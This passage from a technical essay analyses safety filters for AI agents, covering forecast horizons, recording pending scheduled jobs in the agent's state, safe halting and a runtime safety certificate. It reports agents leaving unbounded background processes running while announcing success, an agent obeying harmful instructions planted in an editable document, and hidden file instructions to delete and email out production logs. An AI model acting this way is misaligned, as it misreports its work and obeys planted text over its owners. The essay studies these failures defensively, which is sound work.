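Now suppose a filter checks an action at time 0 and keeps running afterwards, always predicting a time $N$ ahead. Without a repair, the action will cause harm at time $D$. There are two cases:

- If $D \leq N$, the first forecast already contains the harm, and the filter blocks the action.
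- If $D > N$, the filter allows the action. The harm enters the forecast at time $D-N$, which leaves a time $N$ for the repair. The repair succeeds if $N \geq L$.

So $N \geq L$ is enough, however large $D$ is. If two harms take equally long to repair, one that is a year away doesn't need a longer forecast than one that is a month away.

If a filter stops when the session ends at time $S$, its last forecast reaches only to $S+N$. The filter therefore needs $N \geq D-S$, as well as enough time for the repair. When the session is short and the delay is long, the horizon has to cover almost all of $D$.

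A filter that runs at intervals needs slightly more than $L$, because the harm may enter the forecast just after a check. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments*, prove a rule of this kind for self-driving cars among stationary obstacles. If a car makes a new plan every $\tau_{\text{plan}}$ seconds and can always stop within $\tau_{\text{stop}}$ seconds, each plan must cover a time

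$$T \geq \tau_{\text{plan}} + \tau_{\text{stop}}.$$

If a car makes a new plan every half second and takes 2 seconds to stop, each plan must cover at least 2.5 seconds. The car's sensors must cover one more planning interval, so their range must be at least the distance the car travels in 3 seconds at top speed.

### The cleanup job under two kinds of filter

For the cleanup job, we take the harm to be the permanent loss of the first files on about 4 April, so $D$ is 34 days. We assume the repair takes two days, in which somebody reads the alert, cancels the job and restores the deleted files from the backups.

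| Horizon | First warning if the filter keeps running | Result | If the filter stops after the 40-minute session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 April | Too late for the first files | No warning |
| 3 days | 1 April | The company recovers every file | No warning |
| 14 days | 21 March | The company recovers every file | No warning |
| 35 days | 1 March, before the agent schedules the job | The filter blocks the job | The filter blocks the job |

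The company could also count a file's disappearance from the disk as the harm. $D$ is then 20 days, and the company only has to cancel the job to repair the problem, which might take an hour. A continuous filter with a one-day horizon would warn the company on 20 March, before the job had deleted anything. A filter that stops when the session ends would need a horizon of almost 20 days.

To work like this, the filter has to run on a schedule. Many filters run only when the agent proposes an action, so they would do nothing between 1 March and the agent's next session. The filter also needs permission to cancel the job, or a way to alert someone who can.

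The rule $N \geq L$ rests on three assumptions. The first is that the effect stays visible to the filter. A filter with a one-week horizon could have warned the pension fund UniSuper a week before it lost its private cloud, but only if the forecast had included the one-year term that nobody knew about.

The effect must also stay cancellable. If nobody can stop what an action starts, a warning after the agent has acted is too late. The filter can only prevent the effect by blocking the action in advance, which requires a horizon of at least $D$.

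Finally, later actions must not lengthen $L$. If the agent copies the cleanup job to 200 servers on 10 March, restoring the files may take two weeks instead of two days, and three days' warning is no longer enough. The filter therefore has to check how each new action affects the repairs that may still be necessary. Repairs can also delay each other. If ten two-day repairs fall due together and one administrator has to do them all, the administrator needs 20 days' warning.

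### What a longer horizon costs

The simplest way to handle a long delay is to look further ahead, but the work can grow very quickly. With 35 possible moves per position, each extra ply multiplies the number of chess positions by 35, and a full search of 80 plies would reach about $10^{123}$ positions. Berliner wrote a program that followed only 1.5 to 3 moves per position on average. It regularly searched 10 plies deep, when the best programs of the day reached 5. It solved some deep problems this way but missed others that a shallow search of every move would have solved.

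Forecasting a single scheduled job takes less work. If the forecast assumes the agent does nothing, it only has to cover the different ways other people and programs might behave.

A longer forecast also gives errors more time to build up. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that a planner with an imperfect model can do better with a shorter horizon, even with unlimited computation. The planner multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. This gives a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so $\gamma = 0.9$ means about 10 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$ about 100. The task is scored with a fixed factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, and the planner may use any $\gamma$ up to that value.

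The planner estimates how the world works from $n$ observations of each action in each state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss compared with perfect planning is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies (complete rules for choosing actions) that would be best under at least one way the world might work.

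The first term is the loss from neglecting late rewards, and it vanishes when $\gamma = \gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from relying on a flawed model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as data accumulate. If $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, extending the horizon from 10 to 100 steps removes a first term of $90R_{\max}$ but makes the second at least 100 times larger. The bound is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate horizon, which lengthens as the model improves.

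The researchers explain this as overfitting. With a very short horizon, only the policy with the highest immediate rewards can come out best, but with a long one almost any policy can, so the planner may pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model. In tests on 1,000 small random worlds with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, the best $\gamma$ was on average well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data.

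*POMRL* (2022) also finds that the best horizon lengthens as the model improves. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) studies agents that cannot observe the whole state and notes that a few states can be the only reason a problem needs a long horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) proposes setting the horizon separately for each state, based on how much model error accumulates around it. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari examine when a short horizon causes little loss even with an accurate model.

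All of this concerns expected total reward, which is a poor guide to rare disasters. A planner with a short horizon may get more reward on average and still miss a deletion on day 34. In addition, overfitting comes from choosing among many policies, so it should have less effect on a filter that only forecasts what one job will do.

Recent experiments with *world models*, which are learned simulators that a planner uses to try out actions, show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of trained models on four simulated control tasks. The best horizons were between 6 and 14 steps. Lengthening the horizon from the standard 6 steps to 20 raised the score by 5% on one task, lowered it by 9%, 16% and 86% on the others, and made planning take three to five times as long.

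Accuracy over one step does not justify a long forecast. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of one world model, with 50 trials per setting. At the longer of two horizons, plans from the two versions that best predicted the next step did worse than random actions. Small errors feed into every later prediction, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains, and a planner may then choose a plan that succeeds in the forecast only because of those errors. As with displacement, the search favours plans whose faults the forecast does not show.

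Larger time steps can make predictions further ahead more accurate. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), one model needed up to 16 steps to predict a robot's situation two seconds ahead, while another did it in a single step. The model with smaller steps was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the single-step model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports that planning quality depends on errors in the variables that affect the decision, not on total error. Both findings favour the cleanup forecast, which only has to add two known periods instead of simulating 34 nights of server activity.

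Where the future is uncertain, a filter could instead guard against everything that might happen. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) describes the result for a robot in a crowd. The area each person might have reached grows with time until it covers the whole space and every state counts as an inevitable collision state. Similarly, a filter that accounted for everything anyone might do to a server over the next year would find a possible disaster after almost any action.

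For some harms, no horizon is known to be long enough. Fraichard notes that a collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future. A filter that keeps running can handle an unknown delay if the harm becomes predictable at least $L$ before it happens. The harm from a corrupted ledger may not be predictable that early, because somebody can open the ledger and rely on a wrong figure at any moment. The filter would have to count the corruption itself as the harm, which reduces $D$ to zero.

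## Recording pending effects in the agent's state

Imagine two servers that hold the same files and run the same programs on the evening of 1 March, but an agent has scheduled the nightly deletion job on only one of them. Any forecast based only on the files and running programs must be the same for both. By the end of March, only one server will have lost files, so the forecast is wrong about at least one of them, however far ahead it extends.

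A server's full state includes its schedule, so a check that leaves out the schedule uses only the *visible state*. A description of the world has the *Markov property* if it contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. The visible state of the two servers lacks this property because their futures also depend on what the agent did earlier.

Control engineers have the same problem with machines that respond late. Their standard solution is to include in the state any commands that have not yet taken effect.

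### A car that responds one step late

Take the car that drives towards a wall, and suppose that each command now takes effect one step late. The car is 6 units from the wall and its speed is 4. What happens next depends on the command the driver gave one step ago:

| Command already given | State once it takes effect | Room needed to stop | Can the driver still avoid a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
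| Brake | $d=3, v=3$ | 3 | Yes |
| Hold speed | $d=2, v=4$ | 6 | No |
| Accelerate | $d=1, v=5$ | 10 | No |

A photograph and a speedometer reading would be the same in all three cases.

Now let every action take effect $m$ steps late. The *augmented state* consists of the present state and the last $m$ actions:

$$x_t = (s_t, a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \dots, a_{t-m}).$$

At each step the oldest of these actions takes effect, so $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_{t-m})$. That action then leaves the list and $a_t$ joins it. The augmented state has the Markov property, and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral thesis, notes that adding older actions would be redundant. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) traces the idea of augmenting the state to publications from 1987 and 1992. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) still describes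 it as the standard exact method.

The same method works when the delay is in the sensors instead of the brakes. The augmented state then consists of the last state the agent has seen and the actions it has taken since.

Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020), in *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, work out which augmented states are safe. If nothing disturbs the system, there are two conditions:

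1. The system stays within its limits while the pending actions take effect.
2. The state it then reaches lies in an invariant set of the same system without the delay.

For the car, the second condition is the familiar $d \geq v(v-1)/2$, applied to the state after the pending command. If disturbances are possible, both conditions need a margin for their possible combined effect during the delay. Liu and colleagues prove that the conditions then describe the largest possible safe set. The conditions also make this set much easier to compute, because engineers only need an invariant set for the original system, not for the larger one that includes the pending actions.

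Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* that a safety filter cannot influence what happens during the delay, because the commands already sent will still act. Their filter therefore judges a new command by the predicted state in which it will take effect. If the length of the delay is uncertain, the prediction may be wrong, so they add a safety margin based on the largest expected error.

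In software, somebody can usually cancel a scheduled job before it runs, so a record of pending effects can help prevent harm as well as predict it.

### What the larger state costs

With 10 possible actions and a delay of 5 steps, each visible state has $10^5 = 100{,}000$ possible action histories. In general, there are $|S||A|^m$ augmented states, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $m$ is the delay in steps. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) proves that policy iteration, a classic planning method, can need a number of rounds proportional to the number of augmented states.

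*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) reports how sensor delay affects the time needed to compute a *shield*, a safety filter that engineers build in advance by treating the surroundings as an opponent trying to cause an accident. The shield had to stop a simulated car from hitting pedestrians even though the car's sensors reported late. Computing it took 0.8 seconds without a delay, 9 seconds with a delay of one half-second step, 34 seconds with two steps and 119 seconds with three, using an efficient method that first discards every state already unsafe under a shorter delay.

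Longer delays also led the shield to make the car brake earlier, because the pedestrian could have moved further from the last reported position. A pedestrian in the model can move 1 metre per step, so after three steps the person may be up to 3 metres away from it. The car never violated the safety rule in these tests.

The 100,000 histories are a problem only for methods that prepare an answer for every possible state. Storing the one history that happened takes five entries. Derman and colleagues use this fact in a learning program that starts from the present state, predicts the effect of each pending action in turn and then chooses an action for the predicted state. In 39 of 42 experiments, with delays of up to 25 steps, the program outperformed both a standard method that ignored the delay and one that used the augmented state.

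A complete list of pending actions still does not make the future certain. Derman and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two states and switches between them with probability $p$ at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1 point if its action matches the state in which the action takes effect. With a delay of $m$ steps and $p \geq 0.5$, the best average is

$$\frac{1+(2p-1)^m}{2}$$

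points per step. For $p = 0.9$, this is 1 without a delay, 0.9 with a delay of one step, 0.66 with five and 0.55 with ten. Random guessing earns 0.5. The list tells the agent what it has done, but not what other causes will do in the meantime.

### When the delay varies

In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues study delays that change from step to step, as when a computer controls a flying robot over WiFi. They add the last $K$ actions to the state, where $K$ is the longest possible total delay. They also add the current delays, so that the program can work out how old its information is and which actions have already taken effect. A standard learning algorithm that used only the latest observation did little better than chance.

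Messages can also arrive out of order. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), the report on the third state arrives before the report on the second. The agent waits for the missing report before using the later one.

These methods need a maximum delay, which software often lacks. The cleanup job first deletes something after 20 days and then runs every night with no end date. An agent might make thousands of tool calls in 20 days, so a short action history would no longer include the one that led to the deletion.

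A more practical record for software has one entry for each pending *effect*. The entry stays until the effect ends or somebody cancels it. The list can then be short even when the delays are long.

To list pending effects, somebody has to recognise which actions have them. An action history avoids this problem because it includes every action. The operators who set up UniSuper's private cloud would have left its deletion off any list of pending effects, because they did not know that a blank field meant a one-year term. A full action log would have contained the setup command, and an engineer who later learned about the default could have searched the log for other clouds with the same problem. It therefore makes sense to keep both. Statistical tests can also reveal some gaps in a state description by checking whether older events still help to predict what happens next.

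### Scheduled jobs

For a scheduled job, the record should contain at least the owner, the time and the effect. On the evening of 1 March, the visible state of the server in the cleanup example is roughly this:

- The folder holds files dated 19 February to 1 March.
- The backup system keeps copies for 14 days.
- The server is working normally.

The augmented state adds one entry:

- **Effect:** delete every file in the folder that is older than 30 days
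- **Time:** every night, starting tonight, with no end date
- **Owner:** the employee who asked the agent to free disk space
- **To cancel:** remove the line from the server's schedule

The two versions can answer different questions:

| Question on 1 March | Visible state only | With the pending job |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the files there? | Yes | Yes |
| Will the server delete anything tonight? | Unknown | No, the oldest file is only 10 days old |
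| When will the first files leave the disk? | Unknown | About 21 March |
| When will the first loss become permanent? | Unknown | About 4 April |
| How can the company prevent it? | Unknown | Cancel the job |
| Will anybody need the files later? | Unknown | Unknown |

A scheduler can list all of its own jobs, so this part of the record can be complete. Listing everything that might happen later is harder, because each user account on a Linux server can have its own schedule, and an agent may also use a cloud service's scheduler or ask an outside service to send an email next week. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design proposal, adds unfinished tool calls and access tokens the agent has passed on, both of which are easy to forget. For calls that nobody can cancel, it suggests recording how to compensate for their effects.

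A list of scheduled jobs also leaves out programs that run in a continuous loop, which may do the same work.

### What agents left running

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed such loops in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). They gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, memory files and access to the chat service Discord, and let them run any command. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that can wake an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist and can run scheduled jobs.

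In one series of tests, a researcher who did not own the agents tried to trap them in endless tasks. The researcher first asked an agent, Ash, to watch its files until nothing changed. Ash waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped. Next, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to watch whether that file became out of date. Ash announced "Setup Complete!" after starting two background programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, neither of which had a stopping condition.

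The researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly named the problems, including wasted resources and programs that would be "Hard to manage/kill later". But it left the two existing programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In another test, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. According to Shapira and colleagues, the agents started such processes in response to requests that seemed to call for something temporary, then reported success and moved on.

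These case studies show that such failures happen but don't measure how often. Ash and Flux both used Kimi K2.5, a model from early 2026 that newer ones have since overtaken. Still, Ash could describe the risk when asked about the ten files, which suggests that the problem was not a lack of knowledge. Nothing in the system made Ash record the two programs or give them an end date.

The study also found that scheduled jobs often failed to start, partly because of bugs in OpenClaw. A list of pending effects can therefore both omit programs that are already running and include jobs that will never run.

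Cancelling a job can introduce further errors. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents in October 2026. In all five runs with Claude Code, the tool for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from the agent's list, but the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped its tasks correctly. Google's Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. A company should therefore compare an agent's task list with the operating system's list of running processes.

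Li and colleagues also found that resuming an old Claude Code session restored a scheduled task but not the session's permission settings. The task did not start in their test, which ran without the program's interactive interface. They recommend that an agent ask for approval again before restoring a schedule.

Some systems at least show an agent its pending work. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a manager that tracks whether each background task is running, completed, failed or stopped, and notifies the agent when a task ends. Springdrift, the system for long-lived agents, puts pending and overdue jobs into the model's input at the start of every cycle. When the input gets too long, it shortens other parts first. Brady rightly points out that an agent that has to look up its jobs must first decide to look, and may not know there is anything to find. Brady's evidence comes from one deployment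 with one operator and does not show whether displaying the jobs prevents delayed harm.

### Software versions

For a change that spreads gradually, the record should list which version each machine has. In the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, a good file was weak evidence that the next one would be good, because the change had reached only part of the database cluster.

Suppose a harmful change has reached 3 of 10 database machines, and every five minutes a query runs on one machine chosen at random and produces a file. The next file has a 30% chance of being bad. Over an hour, with 12 queries, the chance of at least one bad file is $1 - 0.7^{12}$, or about 99%. Someone who sees only the latest good file cannot calculate either probability. If the change continues to spread, the risk is higher.

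A company can usually list all the machines it manages, but its list of their software versions is a delayed observation, because a machine may have changed since its last report. A machine that is switched off may also install an old update when it starts again. A software maker knows even less about the copies on its customers' computers, so a careful forecast for those computers has to allow for every version that could still be in use.

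Knowing every version may also not be enough. Before Google's outage in June 2025, a complete list of versions would have shown the new code in every region, but not that a policy with blank fields could make it fail. Predicting the failure would have required a record that also included the policies, and somebody who knew how the code handled a blank field.

### Readers of data

When an agent alters data, the harm depends on who uses the data and when. If the agent has corrupted an accounting ledger that a tax program will read on 31 March, the company has until then to correct it. Listing the known readers and when they will read the data gives a date to some delays that would otherwise be open-ended.

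Such lists are rarely complete. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google described *undeclared consumers*, programs that use a machine learning model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. An engineer who improves the model may unknowingly break one of these programs. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access so that every program needs permission to read the output.

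Permissions show who may read the data directly, and access logs show who has done so, but neither shows who receives a copy by email.

*Data lineage* tools help with copies by recording which data went into which other data. With the open standard OpenLineage, for example, each job records what data it read and wrote. A company can then find the reports based on a corrupted ledger. But these records miss any figure that somebody pastes into a private spreadsheet, because no program records that step.

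An agent's own notes need similar tracking. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents load notes from earlier sessions into the model's input. Deleting a note file did not remove every copy, because the text was also in the session's record.

The agent that stored the data can also be the one that reads it later. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions disguised as holidays. Ash followed them and tried to get other agents to shut down. The link in Ash's memory did not need to change, so checking only the memory file could have missed the danger. A useful record would also have shown that Ash relied on the document and that somebody other than Ash's owner could edit it.

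A list of readers cannot include those whose need for the data is not yet known. In the cleanup example, the company cannot know on 1 March that an auditor will ask for the files on 30 June, but it may know that the law requires it to keep them for several years. The company can record that duty, and a check on 1 March can compare it with the 30-day limit in the deletion job.

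## When halting an agent is safe

A terminal safe set keeps a system safe only if some controller keeps acting while the system is in it. The car driving towards the wall is in its terminal set at $d = 6, v = 4$, because full braking stops it right at the wall. If the driver faints at that moment and the car keeps its speed, it hits the wall in the second step.

A software agent's session can also end in a state that stays safe only if further tool calls follow, such as cancelling a job or restoring a file. The agent makes no calls after it stops, so these steps won't happen unless another person or program takes over.

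### Unattended and attended safe states

A state is *safe when unattended* if no harm follows when the agent does nothing further. Write $f_0(s)$ for the state that follows $s$ under inaction and $U$ for the set of harmful states. Then $s$ is safe when unattended if

$$f_0^k(s) \notin U \quad \text{for all } k \geq 0,$$

where $f_0^k$ means applying $f_0$ $k$ times. A state is *safe only when attended* if it fails this condition but a named person or program can keep the system out of $U$ by continuing to act. A car at rest on a level road is safe when unattended. A moving car with enough room to brake is safe only when attended.

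| State when the agent stops | If nobody acts | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Every file is in place and no job is pending | No harm | Nobody |
| The nightly deletion job of 1 March is on the schedule | Files leave the disk from about 21 March | An administrator, who must cancel the job by 20 March |
| A tax program will read a corrupted ledger on 31 March | The company files a wrong tax return | An accountant, who must correct the ledger by 30 March |
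| A website's security certificate, which the agent normally renews, has 10 days left | Browsers reject the website after 10 days | A renewal program, which must take over within 10 days |

The certificate example shows that a state can need attention even if the agent has started nothing harmful. A state is attended only if someone knows about the task, has the access to do it and can finish before the deadline, so a person who might happen to look at the schedule is not enough.

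Spacecraft engineers make the same distinction when one craft approaches another. According to *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025), an approaching craft is *passively safe* if it will not collide even after losing all its thrusters, and *actively safe* if it can still use its remaining thrusters to avoid a collision.

Elango, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit*, plan flights to Gateway, a space station design for an orbit around the Moon, that are passively safe at every moment. Let $A$ be a zone around the station that the craft must not enter, and let $B_t(\tau)$ be the set of all states at time $t$ from which a craft drifting with its engines off would be in $A$ at time $t + \tau$. The craft's state $x(t)$ must satisfy

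$$x(t) \notin \bigcup_{0 \leq \tau \leq t_s} B_t(\tau),$$

where $t_s$ is 24 hours. If the engines fail at any point of the approach, the craft stays out of the zone for at least a day. The plan also has to be safe if a thruster fires for less time than intended, much as an agent might crash halfway through a change.

The 24-hour limit is a compromise. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) notes that the drifting craft should be safe for all future time, but that in practice engineers check only a finite period. A day may be enough if a crew can regain control by then, but it would be far too short for the cleanup job.

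The 2016 paper favors active safety, because a craft that can use its engines has more ways to escape and can fly a better normal mission. Agents face a similar trade-off. If every state in a session had to be safe unattended, an agent could not take a website offline for a ten-minute upgrade, since stopping halfway would leave the website down. A more workable rule allows states that need attention while the agent is working, but requires the session to end either in a state that is safe unattended or with a handover to somebody who has accepted the remaining task.

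### What a stop leaves running

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state. It compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators follow a fixed sequence because a sudden stop can cause the explosion or leak they wanted to prevent. A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and somebody has to deal with each of them.

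Stopping an agent can start something new. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. That task has to be disabled before the agent stops. Lu proposes a shutdown controller, outside the agent's reach, that records everything the agent has started or delegated. When a stop is ordered, the controller cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and withdraws the agent's access. A separate program then checks that nothing is still running. If a service must continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks. The controller also cannot undo changes to another organisation's systems.

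An agent's last tool call may keep running after the agent is stopped. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks. In each, at least one ordinary kind of tool could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which the cancellation did not reach. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a similar fault in its own software. When a user interrupted a 30-second command, the message "aborted before completion" appeared immediately, but the command ran to the end in all three trials. These delays are short and usually involve only one call, but a check made right after the stop can still miss a change that is about to happen.

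In a stricter interruption test from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an agent may hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint and report its status, but it fails if it continues without explicit permission. A held operation can be resumed later, but holding it is safe only if nothing else can release it.

### A certificate that covers every agent

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) designed a safety filter that halts the agent as a fallback. They prove a limit on the risk that holds for any model behind the filter. This matters because companies replace their language models every few months, so a proof about one model soon becomes useless.

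The filter represents the state of a session with a few *Boolean predicates* rather than the whole transcript. Engineers choose these predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the agent has write permission" or "the agent is in a protected folder". Four predicates give at most 16 states. The possible actions are a fixed list of tool call types, including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a human. A *shield* is a table of the calls the agent may make in each state, and it always permits HALT.

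The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. The state has the Markov property, so the present state and the next call determine the probabilities of what follows.
2. Harm is permanent: the system never leaves an unsafe state.
3. From every state that is not already unsafe, HALT leads with certainty to a safe final state.
4. The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model made it.

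Let $P(s'\,|\,s,a)$ be the probability that call $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $D(s)$ be the calls the shield permits in $s$. The worst-case risk $V_k(s)$ is the highest probability with which any permitted behaviour reaches an unsafe state within $k$ more calls. It is always 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in the final state after HALT. Everywhere else, $V_0(s) = 0$ and

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

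Because the recursion takes a maximum, it uses the risk of the most harmful permitted call at every step. If one permitted call leads to harm with probability 0.02 and another with probability 0.01, it uses 0.02. However a language model chooses its calls, even at random or based on the whole transcript, its risk is an average over the permitted calls and so cannot exceed the maximum.

### Estimating the risk from logs

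Nobody knows the probabilities $P$ exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of earlier sessions. Earlier results influence which calls an agent makes next, which can bias the estimates. To avoid this bias, engineers decide in advance how many observations $n_0$ to use for each pair of state and call, and use only the first $n_0$.

Around each estimate $\hat P$ they place a *confidence set*, which contains all the probabilities that the data cannot rule out. These are the distributions whose differences from $\hat P$, added up over all possible results, come to at most

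$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}}.$$

$k$ is the number of possible results of the call, $R$ is the number of pairs with an uncertain result, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that at least one of the sets is wrong. $\beta$ is about 0.064 with 4,000 observations, two possible results, 96 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$. The calculation may then shift up to 3.2 percentage points of probability from the better result to the worse one.

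If the logs contain fewer than $n_0$ observations of a pair, its confidence set includes every distribution over the possible results, so the worst result counts as certain. The guarantee therefore doesn't require the logs to contain any accidents, but it fails unless the engineers list every possible result of each call.

The final calculation repeats the recursion with the worst probabilities in each confidence set:

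$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the logs, $\bar V_T(s)$ is an upper bound on the true risk over $T$ calls for every controller that makes only the calls the shield permits. A company can therefore replace the model without repeating the calculation, as long as the tools, permissions and environment stay the same. To build a shield, a program starts by permitting every call, then forbids calls one at a time until the certified risk is within the company's risk limit.

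### Results in a file system

Baheri and Wei tested the method in a simulated file system. The agent had to get confirmation and then change a file in a protected production folder. It could cause harm by giving itself access to production before the confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 sessions of a careful scripted agent that never did either.

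A simpler shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact. Neither kind of harm had ever occurred, so it gave both a probability of zero and certified a risk of zero, yet an adversarial controller caused harm in every repetition of the test. The same controller caused no harm with the new shield, which forbade only 4.2% of the 96 pairs of state and call. A rule that forbade every pair with fewer than ten observations was equally safe but ruled out 80.2% of them.

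The researchers then tested seven controllers with the same shield. These were the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, with the models and the agent each in a deterministic and a randomised version. In about a quarter of the sessions, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the worst controller caused harm in 84.7% of its sessions. With it, none caused harm in a total of 1,050 sessions, which puts the upper limit on each controller's rate of harm at about 2%, at 95% confidence.

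A blocked call did not necessarily end the task, because the agent could try again up to three times. One model with 3 billion parameters usually changed the permissions before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked this, the model often went back and asked, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. The deterministic version of the smallest model always began with the forbidden call and never completed the task. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but the proof also covers stronger ones. The simple environment is a bigger limitation.

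### Testing for a missing predicate

The guarantee depends on the predicates containing everything that matters for the next step. Baheri and Wei test this statistically by checking, for each pair of state and call, whether the previous state still helps to predict the next state. If it does, the predicates are missing something.

With the full set of predicates, the test raised no alarm on any of the 15 pairs with enough data. Deleting the predicate that recorded whether the agent had obtained confirmation led to alarms on 4 of 7 pairs, because the deleted fact had left a trace in the sequence of states.

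The test can show that a set of predicates is inadequate, but not that it is adequate. It covers only pairs that appear often in the logs and looks back only one step. Looking back further requires much more data. When the researchers added the previous call to the test, the number of alarms fell from 4 to 2.

Small gaps in the state can also add substantially to the certified risk. If the probabilities for a state and call can differ by up to $\eta$ depending on earlier history, the certified risk over $T$ calls may rise by as much as $T\eta/2$. For a task of 10 calls, $\eta = 0.01$ can add up to 0.05, which was the entire risk budget in the file system.

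A missing predicate for a pending job would be even harder to detect. Suppose the logs come from 40-minute sessions and the job first causes harm after 20 days. The logs would end before the job made a difference, so every recorded next state would look the same with or without it, and the test would show no dependence on the past.

### Why a pending job breaks the guarantee

Baheri and Wei's assumption about HALT requires that stopping is always possible and that it is enough to prevent further harm, though they write that it means only the first. Stopping is enough in their file system, where none of the tools starts anything that acts later. But if a harmful job is already scheduled on a server, it will still run after HALT ends the agent's calls.

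A predicate such as "a harmful job is pending" would give the state the right information, as pending actions do when engineers add them to a machine's state. But adding it would not solve the problem by itself, because the calculation would still set the risk after HALT to zero.

The proof that a suitable shield always exists also relies on this assumption. A shield that permits only HALT has a calculated risk of zero, so it meets any budget. But if a job already pending when the session starts has a 0.3 probability of causing harm, the real risk under this shield is 0.3. The strictest possible shield would then be one of the worst, because it prevents the agent from cancelling the job.

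The limit of $T$ calls causes a separate problem, because the calculation stops after the last permitted call even if the agent never uses HALT. In the cleanup example, the first deletion comes 20 days later without any further call, so the calculated risk is zero for that reason too. Raising $T$ from 10 to 1,000 would not help, because an agent that has stopped makes no more calls.

The same change fixes both problems. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that harm follows if the agent stops in state $s$, given any arrangements for someone to take over. The recursion should start with $V_0(s) = h(s)$ instead of 0, and HALT in state $s$ should also carry the risk $h(s)$. For a state that is safe when unattended, $h(s) = 0$ and nothing changes. The proof still works as long as the estimate of $h(s)$ is not too low.

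Finding $h(s)$ is difficult because ordinary session logs do not contain it. A company would have to check what happened after earlier sessions or, as with the cleanup job, calculate the consequences from the schedule and the age of the files.

### A job with a 30% chance of harm

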